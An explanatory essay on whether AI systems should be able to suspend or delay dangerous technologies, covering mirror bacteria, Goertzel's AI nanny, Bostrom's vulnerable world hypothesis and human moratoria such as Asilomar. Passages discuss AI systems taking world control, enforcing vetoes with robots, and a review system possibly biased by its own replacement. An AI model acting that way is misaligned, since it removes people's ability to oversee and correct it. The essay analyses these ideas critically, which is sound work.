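# Should AI systems have authority to suspend or delay dangerous technologies, and who would decide?

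## What would it mean for an AI system to suspend a technology?

Governments, research funders and scientific bodies sometimes stop work on a technology because they judge it too dangerous. Some writers on artificial intelligence have proposed giving part of that power to an AI system, which would halt or slow technologies it found dangerous and help speed up those that protect people. How much power the system would have depends heavily on the details.

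Suppose a university laboratory plans work towards a mirror bacterium, a cell whose molecules are mirror images of those in natural life and which might therefore escape immune defences and spread. The university has given an AI review system authority over hazardous biology, and the system reads the plan and orders the laboratory to stop. Adamala and Glass, two synthetic biologists who once worked towards a mirror cell themselves, now want such research to end unless compelling evidence shows that the risks are acceptable (*Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*).

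The system could make a false suspension, stopping a technology that would have been safe enough to proceed, or miss a danger, allowing a technology that it should have stopped. Checking its judgement in this case would be hard. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* points out that the 300-page technical report behind the scientists' warning uses the words "may" and "possible" hundreds of times. Nobody knows how a mirror organism would spread or whether anyone could contain it, and the order forbids the experiment that would settle the matter.

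Even if the biology is right, the laboratory's staff can ask why they have to obey. Legitimacy is the right to make binding decisions for others, which is different from being good at making them. A mediocre safety inspector may well have the right to close the laboratory, even though a far more capable toxicologist with no official role does not.

A third question is who controls the system. Somebody trained it and wrote the rules it applies. Somebody may also hold an override, which is the power to cancel a single decision, or the power of revocation, which withdraws the system's authority altogether. Reliability, legitimacy and control are separate questions, and a system can easily do well on one and badly on another. For example, a single company might control a very accurate system, while a parliament might lawfully appoint one that is bad at microbiology.

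### Where a stop can fall

An order to stop a technology can apply at four stages. Research is finding out whether and how something can be done. Development turns the finding into a working organism, device or model. Release puts it beyond its makers' control, through sale, publication or escape. Use is whatever people do with it afterwards. The stages overlap, since publishing a method is a kind of release even if no product exists.

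Suspending a technology early in its development directly affects few people, but it prevents every later application, including beneficial ones. Suspending it once it is in use can forbid one application and allow the rest, but someone then has to monitor everyone who has the technology.

For the mirror bacterium, waiting until release would probably be too late. Containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, which summarises a report by the research organisation RAND. The review system would therefore have to stop the work during research or development. But individual mirror molecules are promising as drugs because the body does not break them down, and The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* favours letting that work continue.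 The system would have to distinguish useful chemistry from a step towards a living cell, and the field has no established mechanism for identifying which research to restrict and which to monitor, according to RAND's *Mirror life research trajectories*.

There is a similar dispute in AI policy about the stage at which to intervene, except that AI itself is the technology being judged. Some people want to intervene while a developer is still building a model. Critics argue that constraining models holds back productive applications and prevents little harm. *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* sets out both positions without trying to settle the debate, though it describes many of the critics' points as compelling.

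### Five degrees of power

"Authority to suspend" can mean anything from issuing a strongly worded report to locking a laboratory. Five degrees are worth distinguishing, most easily by what would happen to the laboratory if no human acted.

| Degree of power | What the system does about the mirror bacterium | If no human acts |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | Sends the laboratory and its funder an assessment | Work continues |
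| Refer to human review | Sends the plan to a committee that can stop it | Work continues |
| Impose a temporary stay | Orders a stop of, say, 60 days | Work resumes on day 61 |
| Impose a suspension | Orders a stop with no end date | Work stays stopped |
| Enforce a veto | Locks the DNA synthesiser and blocks orders for materials | Work stays stopped, even if the laboratory defies the order |

An AI system that only gives advice leaves the decision, and the blame for it, with people. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Bostrom (2002) wrote that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, "could advise us on policy", among other roles. But a funder that follows every recommendation without reading it has given the AI more authority than its rules state.

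An AI system that refers plans to people for review controls what they look at. Bostrom suggested a similar role without AI, a public watchdog with authority to commission peer review of physics experiments in advance to guard against disasters. His reason was that existing reviews were ad hoc and often relied on the integrity of researchers with a personal stake in going ahead. An AI system in the watchdog's place would not make decisions about the experiment itself. But a dangerous plan that it failed to refer might get no review, and a system that referred everything would give reviewers more than they could handle.

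The largest jump comes between referral and the temporary stay. From that point on the system holds a delegated veto, the power to stop a technology without prior human approval of that stop. A temporary stay is the mildest form, since it ends on a fixed date unless a named human body renews it. A mistaken stay costs the laboratory 60 days, and a longer stop needs a person willing to sign for it. (The rules would also have to forbid the system from issuing a fresh stay on day 61, or the date means nothing.)

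A suspension lasts until someone with authority lifts it, so human inaction now keeps the technology stopped. A busy or timid committee can do this for years by never meeting. Officials also have an incentive to leave the order in place, because they may take the blame for a disaster if they lift it and turn out to be wrong, while hardly anyone will blame them for a drug that was never developed. Suspensions would therefore probably tend to last longer than the reasons for them.

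Up to this degree, the order works only because people comply with it or because courts and police make them. Their ability to refuse is a crude but real check on a bad decision, and enforcement by machine removes much of it. Building a stop into a device is an old idea. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, gives the example of permissive action links, locks that from the 1960s prevented people from using a nuclear weapon without a code. He also notes that military resentment delayed their introduction for years, and that officers may have set the codes to a string of zeros. So a stop built into hardware can still depend on the cooperation of the people who maintain it.

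A lock in one university cannot stop work at a laboratory in another country, and enforcement across borders is a much more serious matter. Bostrom argued that if a country pressed ahead with self-replicating nanotechnology before defences existed, and persuasion failed, other states might have to use force. He was writing about decisions made by a powerful nation or a coalition of states, not by a machine.

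Stage and degree can vary independently. For example, a university could let a system block individual DNA orders but only advise on which research to fund. Someone who says that AI should or should not be able to stop technologies hasn't said much unless they specify both.

### Delay as part of a policy

An AI system that judges which technologies to suspend would serve a policy that also speeds up other technologies. Bostrom introduced this policy in 2002 as "differential technological development", which he defined as "trying to retard the implementation of dangerous technologies" while speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. The more recent name is differential technology development, and the aim is for protective technologies to arrive before the ones that increase risk.

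Bostrom doubted that bans would work. He thought it was probably impossible to prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential, and that a single breach of a ban on a self-replicating weapon could be fatal. But people do have some influence over how fast technologies arrive and in what order, so he proposed using that influence. In biotechnology, for instance, he wanted to promote vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

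Twenty years later, *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs et al., 2022) recast the idea as a tool for research funders, regulators and companies. When they announced the paper, Sandbrink and colleagues defined risk-increasing technologies as those that damage society, either insidiously or through their potential to cause a catastrophe. Risk-reducing technologies modify the dangerous technology to make it safer, defend against it without changing it, or replace it with something that brings similar benefits at less risk. The journal version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), renames the approach but still requires that somebody can anticipate or identify what a technology will do, and that somebody can change when it arrives.

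Sandberg, who co-wrote the paper, gives quantum computers as an example of a risk-increasing technology, because fully developed ones could break nearly all current encryption. The corresponding protective technology is quantum-safe encryption. Its value depends on having it in place before those computers are fully developed.

The pair also shows when a delay is worth having. If someone held back quantum computing for two years, engineers would know what to do with the time. It is less obvious what a pause in work on mirror bacteria would achieve. Researchers might develop defences, although RAND warns that defence could become impossible once the organism exists. They might also find evidence of safety, which Adamala and Glass make their position depend on, but no one can say when it would come. Mirror bacteria therefore look more like a case for suspension than for a 60-day stay. An AI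 judge that orders a delay should at least have to state what the delay is for, so that people can tell whether it is working.

Bostrom's 2002 definition leaves open who "we" are, and he remarks that how far "we" can affect the pace of technology depends on the answer. He treats developments that help attack and defence equally as neutral, unless they come from countries "we identify as responsible", in which case he counts them as an advantage. The policy therefore assumes that someone is entitled to sort technologies, and even countries, into the dangerous and the protective, and it still makes that assumption if an AI system does the sorting.

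### The Collingridge dilemma

Both requirements run into a problem that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in 1980. Early in a technology's life people can still change it, but they do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Yet "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow", as his book puts it in a passage quoted by Genus and Stirling in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018). *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes this later difficulty to groups that have formed around the technology and have an interest in keeping it.

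Even people whose job is to spot dangerous research can miss it. In the 1960s Pyotr Ufimtsev, working in the Soviet Union, studied surfaces that do not reflect radar. According to Sandberg, military censors saw no reason to block publication of the work, and American engineers later translated his book and used it in the stealth bomber project. An AI system might have done better, since it could compare a manuscript with far more information about what engineers elsewhere were trying to build. But some of the missing information is not in any document, because it depends on what people will later invent, buy and do with the technology.

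Sandberg thinks foresight works best when the risk follows from a defining feature of the technology, when the technology improves in small steps, or when it spreads slowly. The mirror bacterium meets the first condition, because its reversed molecules are what would let it escape natural defences. It does poorly on the second, since Homeland Security Newswire reports few reliable warning signs before the first organism. In 2024 the scientists who raised the alarm put the capability at least a decade away, so an order to stop today would disrupt few people, but it would be based on conjecture. Waiting until someone had grown the first mirror cell would give the order a factual basis, but by then it might achieve nothing.

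Greater intelligence would do little to solve the late half of the dilemma. An AI system might recognize, fifteen years in, that a widely used technology was doing serious harm, but the firms, workers and patients who had come to depend on the technology could ignore the system's advice. Only the higher degrees of power would reliably get them to comply. So the dilemma creates pressure to give the system more power at the point when a false suspension would hurt the most people.

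Collingridge still saw ways to control technology. The remedies that Genus and Stirling draw from his work include keeping several technical options open, choosing technologies whose performance tolerates error, managing entrenchment before it sets in, and preferring decisions that people can correct later. For an AI judge, this favours an early temporary stay over an early suspension, at least where waiting does not close off the chance to act. The first version of *Differential technology development* (2022) argued that its approach can still be useful after a technology has spread. Seat belts, for example, made cars less deadly when nobody could have stopped the use of cars. Mirror bacteria are a harder case because there may be no comparable safeguard to add.

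The dilemma applies to the review system too. Its faults would show up only after laboratories had used it for some time. By then, the laboratories would have planned their work around its rulings and perhaps let their own safety committees weaken.

### AI as judge and AI as the technology judged

In the mirror-bacterium case, AI judges the bacterium. When a regulator decides whether a company may release a new AI model, AI is the technology being judged, and the judge may be entirely human. Treating these roles as one causes confusion, because evidence that advanced AI is dangerous strengthens the case for having a powerful judge of AI but weakens the case for making that judge an AI.

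Sandberg treats AI as both a danger and a possible safeguard. He thinks disaster is likely if powerful AI arrives before anyone has a method of ensuring its safety. He also reports an argument he describes as widely debated, that a safe superintelligent AI could detect and solve nearly every other global risk, which gives people a reason to develop it before technologies such as advanced nanotechnology. The two roles can be hard to separate even within biology. AI-supported genomics and laboratory automation may allow many more people to do dangerous work, and a review system that rules on one of those tools is also ruling on AI.

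They merge completely when an AI system rules on the development of its own successors. Suppose the company that built the university's review system wants to train the next version and asks the system whether training would be safe. Approval might lead to the system's own replacement, while refusal would keep it in place. Whether that affects its ruling depends on how training shaped it, and assuming either answer would be rash. Even if the system is indifferent to its own fate, the arrangement is troubling because the company that built it has a financial stake in the ruling. The new version will also probably share data and training methods with the old one, so the system may well miss flaws in its successor that it cannot detect in itself. If the successor then takes over the reviewing, those flaws could affect later rulings too.

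## Why would anyone give a machine this power?

Proposals for a delegated veto mostly come from people who are pessimistic about human institutions. They expect dangerous technologies to get cheaper and arrive faster, and they doubt governments will keep up. Most of these proposals would have an AI system judge technologies that include other AI systems.

### Goertzel's AI nanny

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel worried about the Singularity, the point at which machines far more intelligent than people transform the world, because nobody knew how to make it turn out well. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, Goertzel (2011) suggested first building a less advanced machine to hold back dangerous technology while people worked on the problem.

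The nanny would have general intelligence "somewhat above the human level", perhaps as far above humans as humans are above apes (a generous use of "somewhat"). It would draw on powerful surveillance systems all over the world, online and in physical space. It would control a massive force of robots and have connections to robot factories, self-driving cars and the automation systems of homes and other buildings. It would act by calculating which actions best served an explicit set of goals, which its builders would program in beforehand:

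- a strong inhibition against changing those goals, and another against rapidly changing its own intelligence;
- a mandate to hand over the world, within 200 years, to an AI more intelligent than itself;
- a mandate to help abolish disease, involuntary death and the scarcity of things like food, water and housing;
- a mandate to stop anyone from developing technologies that could keep it from achieving its other goals;
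- a strong inhibition against actions whose results a strong majority of humans would oppose, if they knew about them in advance;
- a mandate to stay open-minded when thoughtful people suggest that it is misinterpreting its goals.

This is the highest degree of power, a veto that the machine enforces itself. Goertzel describes the list as a simplified sketch of a class of systems, so it would be unfair to read it like a statute, but some of the wording matters. The nanny would forbid technologies that threaten its own work, many but not all of which would also threaten people. The list includes no vote, so the nanny would rely on its own forecast of what people would think to respect the majority's views. After 200 years, control would pass to another AI, not back to humans.

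In his *Introduction* to a journal issue on the Singularity, Awret (2012) places Goertzel among those who want to constrain AI both internally, through its values, and externally. Goertzel's proposed AI nanny would have constraints on its own goals and would serve as the external constraint on every other AI project.

Goertzel reached this position by elimination. The inventor Ray Kurzweil favoured giving up only selected dangerous lines of work, but Goertzel thought regulators too slow and unsophisticated to enforce that. Bill Joy and Bill McKibben wanted to give up much more, and he thought rival powers would carry on anyway. Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted to build a "Friendly AI", a superintelligence whose benign goals would survive as it redesigned itself, and Goertzel said nobody had any idea how to do it. He didn't much like his own answer either, and compared the nanny to government, which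 he found odious but necessary.

### Do his premises hold?

Goertzel bases the argument on five premises. He regards the first four as factual claims that are probably but not certainly true, and the fifth as a value judgement.

1. Nobody can practicably halt the exponential advance of technology, even if they want to.
2. As technology advances, individuals and groups can do more and more damage with less intelligence and fewer resources.
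3. As technology advances, humans will increasingly lack the ability to monitor its development worldwide and to head off radically dangerous events.
4. An AI nanny is significantly easier to build than a technology that would very probably bring about a good Singularity.
5. A permanent or very long constraint on new technologies is undesirable.

It is plausible that nobody can halt technology as a whole. Goertzel's example is that if the United States stopped developing AI, synthetic biology and nanotechnology, China and Russia would see a fantastic opportunity. But the nanny is meant to block only some technologies, and people may be able to do that themselves, since scientists and governments have suspended particular lines of work before. Goertzel needs to show that people will fail to stop the few technologies that matter most, but he mainly asserts this.

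The evidence that causing destruction is getting easier is mixed, and how easy it becomes depends on the technology and partly on luck. Goertzel asks what a few hundred brilliant, disaffected young people with scientific training could do for a terrorist group now and in a couple of decades. Biology fits his trend quite well, but nuclear weapons fit it badly because a bomb still needs several kilograms of fissile material, which is very hard to produce. Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, notes that more than seventy years after Hiroshima only nine states had nuclear weapons, and that no other group is believed ever to have had one.

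Goertzel's claim about monitoring is in tension with one of his replies to critics. When they object that the nanny's surveillance would be too hard to build, he answers that surveillance technology is advancing very fast for ordinary commercial and political reasons, and cites David Brin's prediction that everyone will soon be able to see what everyone else is doing. If so, human agencies will have these tools too. They would still lack the staff to watch all the footage, which is a real reason to have AI watch it, but not a reason to give AI the power to rule, which Goertzel also wants.

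Goertzel's claim that a nanny would be easier to build than a Friendly AI has drawn the most direct challenge. He argues that the nanny would mostly leave its own design alone, so its builders wouldn't need to prove that its goals would survive repeated self-modification. That removes one very hard problem, but *Intelligence Explosion* (Muehlhauser and Salamon, 2012) suggested that making a safe nanny would require solving most or all of the problems of making a Friendly AI, according to the reference entry *Nanny AI*. Somebody would still have to make a machine reliably pursue goals containing phrases like "strong majority", and the machine would hold power over the whole world while people found out whether that had worked.

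Goertzel admitted that the difficulty depends on how people build the AI. He expected the first advanced systems to have explicitly written goals, as his own OpenCog did, and thought such systems would be fairly easy to turn into nannies. He wrote that the problem might be more serious if designers only weakly understood what was going on inside the system. He was thinking of copies of the human brain, but the description also fits today's leading models, whose behaviour comes from training rather than from a list of goals in the code. By his reasoning, then, the premise looks weaker now than it did in 2011.

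Even if the premise is true, the nanny may arrive too late. In *The Singularity*, a reply to commentators on his earlier article, the philosopher Chalmers points out that a nanny is harder to build than an ordinary AI of the same intelligence. By the time a nanny exists at one level, ordinary systems will probably exist at the next level up, making the nanny obsolete. An enormous worldwide project with far more resources than any competitor might avoid this. But Chalmers doubts that such coordination is feasible, and he warns that if one project broke away before the nanny was finished, the world could be worse off than if nobody had tried. He still thinks the idea deserves serious consideration. If he is right, the nanny has to be quicker to build than ordinary AI, not just quicker than Friendly AI, which is the comparison Goertzel made.

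The objection to permanent constraints explains why the nanny has an end date, although Goertzel calls the figure of 200 years somewhat arbitrary. If the hard problems remain unsolved by then, he suggests, people could launch the nanny again for another couple of centuries. If someone solves them after 20 years, everyone must still wait the other 180. The abstract of his later paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), allows for a nanny designed to "forestall Singularity eternally", which is hard to reconcile with his premise. A 200-year stop is very different from a 60-day stay, because without a dramatic change in human lifespans, nobody who agreed to it would live to see it end.

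### Who would install it?

One of Goertzel's critics objected that an AI nanny would require a world government. Goertzel answered, "yes it would … sort of". Either one party would have to install it without asking everyone else's permission, or the most powerful governments would have to cooperate far more closely than they do today. He finds both conceivable, and expects cooperation to become much easier once leaders recognise how serious the risks are.

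This concession is a problem for Goertzel's whole argument. He rejects human restraint because rival states would not go along with it, but his plan needs those same states to agree to hand control of the world to a machine. If fear of catastrophe could persuade them to do that, it could presumably persuade them to sign a treaty restricting the dangerous technology. His best answer is probably that installing a nanny takes one agreement, while a treaty needs every later government to keep complying. States might accept a binding enforcer because they don't trust each other to keep a promise. But that one agreement would be much harder to get, since each state would know it could not withdraw.

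The other route is for a single party to impose the nanny by force, which avoids the need for agreement but looks a lot like conquest. Critics also asked Goertzel what would stop the builders from secretly programming the nanny to obey only them. He replied that the builders would have a reason not to, because people who suspected this would probably capture and torture them to get the password. He added that an open, international and democratic process would reduce the risk. Such a process is more reassuring than the threat of torture, but it isn't available on this route.

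His replies about the machine itself vary in quality. He answers the worry that it would become a dictator by saying that power corrupts because of human psychology, and that a machine built to pursue certain goals has no automatic tendency to change them. That is reasonable, but a nanny could keep its original goals and still do terrible things if its builders had specified them badly. He grants that specifying them is hard and has no perfect solution, and that the nanny might misinterpret even the instruction to consider whether it was misinterpreting its instructions. He therefore recommends getting a feel for how it behaves before giving it too much power. He answers only "Oops" to the possibility that someone discovers a fatal flaw just after it takes over, when nobody can undo the mistake.

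Goertzel repeatedly argues that the AI nanny only has to be better than the alternatives. That's a fair standard, but most of the alternatives he considers are grand, such as abandoning advanced technology or building a perfect superintelligence. He says little about more modest measures, such as AI systems that watch for danger and report to people.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom states the worry about easy destruction more precisely by comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and people cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it.

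Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, "a set of capabilities will at some point be attained" which makes the devastation of civilisation "extremely likely", unless civilisation "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as any destructive event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population or a fall of more than half in global GDP lasting over a decade. The semi-anarchic default condition is a world order with three features. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for individuals or small groups to break the law. No reliable mechanism solves global coordination problems, particularly where vital security interests are involved. People's motives also vary widely, with many acting largely from self-interest and a few willing to destroy civilisation even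 if doing so badly harmed them.

A world can be vulnerable in four ways:

| Type | How devastation happens | Bostrom's illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Type-1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that the few people who want it can cause it | Anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery |
| Type-2a | Powerful actors can devastate civilisation and have an incentive to do so | A nuclear first strike becomes safe for whoever launches it |
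| Type-2b | A great many actors gain from slightly harmful actions, and the harms add up | Global warming of 15 or 20 degrees |
| Type-0 | A technology has a hidden risk, and even well-coordinated people go ahead because they misjudge it | A physics experiment starts converting the planet into strange matter |

An AI judge with stopping power would help with some of these more than others. With easy bombs, the hard part is finding the people making them. With global warming, everyone already knows which activities cause the harm, so better detection adds little. A state considering a first strike also knows what it is doing. Superior scientific judgement would matter most for the hidden risks. In 1954 American scientists predicted that the Castle Bravo nuclear test would yield about 6 megatons, within a range of 4 to 8. It yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two lithium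 isotopes in the bomb would not contribute. An AI reviewer might have caught that mistake, although it might also have made the same one if it had learnt its physics from the same people.

Another problem is that any judge, human or machine, who stops a project gives away a hint about the danger. In Bostrom's story of the easy bomb, the physicist Leo Szilard discovers in 1933 that anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with household materials. He can hardly persuade colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why, and telling them would spread the secret. If a government banned nuclear physics, expelled students would wonder why, and some would guess correctly. The more fully an AI judge explains its order to stop a project, the more it may help someone repeat the work, but without an explanation nobody can check whether the order was justified.

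The amount of surveillance needed depends on how easy the technology is to use and how destructive it is. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could make a pathogen that killed billions after a single release, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years under present conditions. A police force that caught 99 out of 100 such teams would stop nearly all the bombs, but the one team it missed could still kill billions with the pathogen.

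### What Bostrom does and does not endorse

Bostrom considers four ways to stabilise a vulnerable world. He sees only limited promise in restricting technological development or changing the range of human motives. Stopping all invention would be unrealistic, and permanent stagnation would, in his view, itself be an existential catastrophe. The other two are extremely effective preventive policing, which catches people before they act, and effective global governance.

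Nick Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" argues that a general capacity to deal with easy mass destruction would require ubiquitous, real-time worldwide surveillance, which in some scenarios would have to be running before anyone invented the technology. Its most extreme illustration is a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI software interprets the recordings and passes suspicious ones to human officers, who decide what to do. Even in this deliberately alarming example, the AI has no veto of its own, though it controls what the officers look at.

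He also lists narrower measures that would partly protect against some dangers. For example, a few closely monitored companies could synthesise DNA for everyone, so that laboratories would not need their own machines.

Bostrom says that arguing for the hypothesis is not a primary purpose of his paper. He considers its truth an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He also says that its implications don't settle whether more surveillance or a more unified world order would be desirable, because other strong considerations lie outside the paper. He does claim that if the world is vulnerable in this way, a general ability to protect it would require far more policing and global governance than exists now. Humans could run both with machine assistance.

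### When states can't protect anyone

The philosopher Émile Torres argues that improved policing by states would fail too. In *Superintelligence and the Future of Governance* (2018), Torres starts from the premise that technologies with both peaceful and harmful uses are giving people outside government more power to attack. Some scholars respond that states should become a little less liberal and watch their citizens more closely. Torres objects that the same spread of power undermines states' ability to enforce their laws at all. People accept a state's authority largely in return for protection, and a state that cannot stop a small group with a pathogen is failing to provide that protection.

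The only plausible way out Torres can see at present is a "supersingleton". A singleton is a single agency that makes decisions at the highest level in the world and can prevent threats to its own position. A supersingleton is one run by a friendly superintelligence, which could detect and neutralise threats that are too numerous and too fast for any state. Torres gives this as a reason to prioritise the problem of controlling superintelligent AI.

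The step from failing states to a ruling superintelligence is large. It assumes that attack will keep outpacing defence even when states have their own AI, which depends on the technology. It also assumes that people can build a friendly superintelligence, which Goertzel considered out of reach. He wanted a nanny to buy time until they could, whereas Torres needs the friendly superintelligence to provide the protection. The supersingleton is no help if the dangerous technologies arrive before it does, and an unfriendly superintelligence arriving first would be a disaster.

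Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017) describes a much narrower arrangement among several possible futures with advanced AI. His "gatekeeper" is a superintelligence whose goal is to prevent anyone from creating another superintelligence, while interfering as little as necessary. The technology it restricts is therefore also AI. Unlike the nanny, the gatekeeper would have no mandate to cure diseases or distribute food, and people could otherwise run their own affairs. But it has no end date, so the world would permanently lose any benefits a second superintelligence could have brought. Tegmark presents the gatekeeper as a scenario to consider, not as a recommendation.

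*Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (Turchin, Denkenberger and Green, 2019) sorts proposals for keeping every AI on Earth safe into four groups. People could prevent advanced AI altogether, use the first superintelligence to block any others, rely on a net of AIs that police one another, or make humans part of the AI. The nanny and gatekeeper proposals both depend on one dominant AI. A ban pursues the same goal through human authority, and a net of AIs pursues it without giving any one system final authority. So people can agree that the world must prevent every dangerous AI without agreeing that a single machine should do it.

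### The argument from speed

Another argument concerns time. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI could soon drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. They illustrate this by imagining the years from 1925 to 2025 compressed into one decade. In that decade, the first atomic test comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert wrote after the real crisis that if they had had to decide within twenty-four hours, they would probably have taken a much riskier course.

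The forecast rests on estimates of how fast research effort is growing. Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year. The computing power available for running AI models grows about 2.5-fold a year, and the models become about ten times more efficient to run each year, so the number of AI "researchers" the world could run grows about 25-fold a year. This adds little to total research effort while AI contributes only a small part of it. Once AI does as much research as humans do, the total starts to grow at roughly the AI's rate.

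MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a century of progress in a decade would require total research effort to grow at least 600-fold, or nearly double each year. This estimate allows for discoveries getting harder to find and for researchers duplicating each other's work. In their conservative scenario, training runs stop growing and AI does not set off a self-sustaining loop of improvements to its own software, but research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold over the decade. When they raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce laboratory equipment, the conservative scenario still exceeds it by a factor of a thousand. They conclude that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not.

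The weakest part of this argument is its first step, that AI will become able to do almost all the mental work of research. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this within two decades and possibly much sooner, partly because the length of machine-learning tasks that AI could complete was doubling about every seven months. That trend has since sped up. The evaluation organisation METR, in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, and the UK AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), estimated about four months. But MacAskill and Moorhouse also warn that benchmark tasks are self-contained and give quick feedback, while real researchers have to choose their problems and wait days for results.

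The acceleration would also be greatest in mathematics and computer science, while high-energy physics and drug development would still have to wait for experiments. So an AI judge might face a flood of new software long before a flood of new organisms, although simulation could replace some laboratory work in synthetic biology.

Speed is a more practical argument for delegation than the nanny idea. If a committee meets monthly and dangerous projects go from proposal to result in a week, many will finish before the committee can review them, so something has to act between meetings. This is a good argument for letting a machine impose a temporary stay, which gives the committee time to review the project, but a much weaker one for letting the machine decide what happens after that.

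### What can wait for better AI

MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss a closely related question, whether people can leave hard decisions until a superintelligence that shares human goals can help, though they do not propose a machine veto. They think waiting makes sense in some cases. Searching for new drugs by hand has limited value if AI will soon search far faster, and they would mostly postpone work on nanotechnology because it will probably arrive late in the process.

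Other decisions cannot wait, sometimes because the danger arrives before an AI that can deal with it. The paper's examples include highly destructive technologies, which may arrive before any AI is capable of screening them, and attempts by people to seize power with the help of moderately capable AI. If such an attempt succeeds, nobody else can use a later, wiser system to restore the balance of power, because the people who took power will control that system.

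Some opportunities also close early. Treaties and institutions take years to negotiate, and AI may not speed that up much. Rivals can strike bargains before they know who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the power after superintelligence to a 20 per cent chance of all of it, but whoever is clearly ahead will lose interest in sharing. Governments would likewise have to agree on who appoints an AI with the power to stop technologies, and who can override it, before anyone knows whose technologies it will stop.

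In their example of a useful delay, humans impose the suspension and AI only gives advice while it lasts. Countries could agree not to send settlement probes beyond the solar system for now, so that people have time to work out how to govern space with the help of superintelligent advisers. More generally, MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend slowing the acceleration, for example through mandatory tests before release, and building AI tools for forecasting and policy advice.

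### Monitoring and authority

Suppose these papers are right about the danger, and somebody orders DNA fragments that would help to build a mirror bacterium, splitting the order among six companies so that none of them sees the whole plan. Software could compare the orders within seconds, while a human team might never notice the connection. Easy destruction and rapid progress are good reasons to use machines for this kind of work. Once the software has raised the alarm, a biosecurity officer can take a day or two to decide whether to refuse the orders, while the DNA stays in the freezer. An automatic hold would be reasonable, because fragments that have shipped may be impossible to recover.

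To justify more than this, someone would have to show that people given a clear, timely warning will still decide worse than the machine, or will not act on the warning. Goertzel comes close to claiming this when he compares the nanny to an intelligent person supervising a room full of chimps, but the comparison assumes the machine's superiority without demonstrating it. Robert Kennedy's remark suggests the opposite. He thought that people had chosen a less risky course because they had more than a day to decide, and a short hold gives people similar time.

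The hardest cases for this view are those where warnings change nothing. A government that is preparing a first strike, or racing to build a weapon before its enemy does, already knows the danger and has accepted it. Better monitoring might help its rivals respond but would not stop it. Only a machine with power over states could do that, and then Goertzel's concession applies: either the states agree to submit to the machine, which means they already have most of the cooperation it was meant to substitute for, or somebody forces it on them.

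## How well do people suspend technologies without machines?

Goertzel's case for an AI nanny assumes that people will fail to stop dangerous technologies. People have tried to stop them several times since the 1970s. In every case below, humans made the decision, about biological technologies in the older cases and about AI in the ones from 2026.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learnt to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In 1971 the biologist Robert Pollack heard about the plan and telephoned Berg to object, and Berg postponed the experiment.

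Three years later Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The signatories admitted that the danger was only potential and that they had very little data. They also called for an international meeting early the next year, so the halt had a rough end date from the start.

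That meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, seven months after the letter. About 140 scientists attended. They agreed that most of the work could go ahead under precautions that were stricter for experiments judged riskier, and that a few experiments should still wait. One precaution was to use bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, made similar rules a condition of its grants in 1976. It began relaxing them at the end of the decade, as the work proved safer than people had feared.

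In hindsight, this was mostly a false suspension. James Watson, who signed the letter, later regarded the alarm as a mistake. But seven months without a few experiments did little harm, and nobody in 1974 could have known that the experiments were safe. The rules that followed probably did more harm. In 1978 a Harvard team had to fly to a British military laboratory to try to clone the human insulin gene under maximum containment, and failed because rat DNA had contaminated its samples. Genentech, a start-up that had built the gene chemically and so escaped the strictest rules, had already succeeded.

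The scientists at Asilomar were also mostly deciding about their own work. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard is, did not think their judgment was enough. In 1976 it stopped the riskier experiments for several months while a panel of residents studied them. The panel then let them resume with extra safeguards.

### Gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger ability. The disputed kind makes viruses spread more easily or cause worse disease, so that scientists can learn what a pandemic strain might look like. By late 2011 two teams, in Rotterdam and Wisconsin, had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets. Flu researchers responded in January 2012 with a voluntary halt, planned for 60 days, that lasted a year while governments worked out safety conditions.

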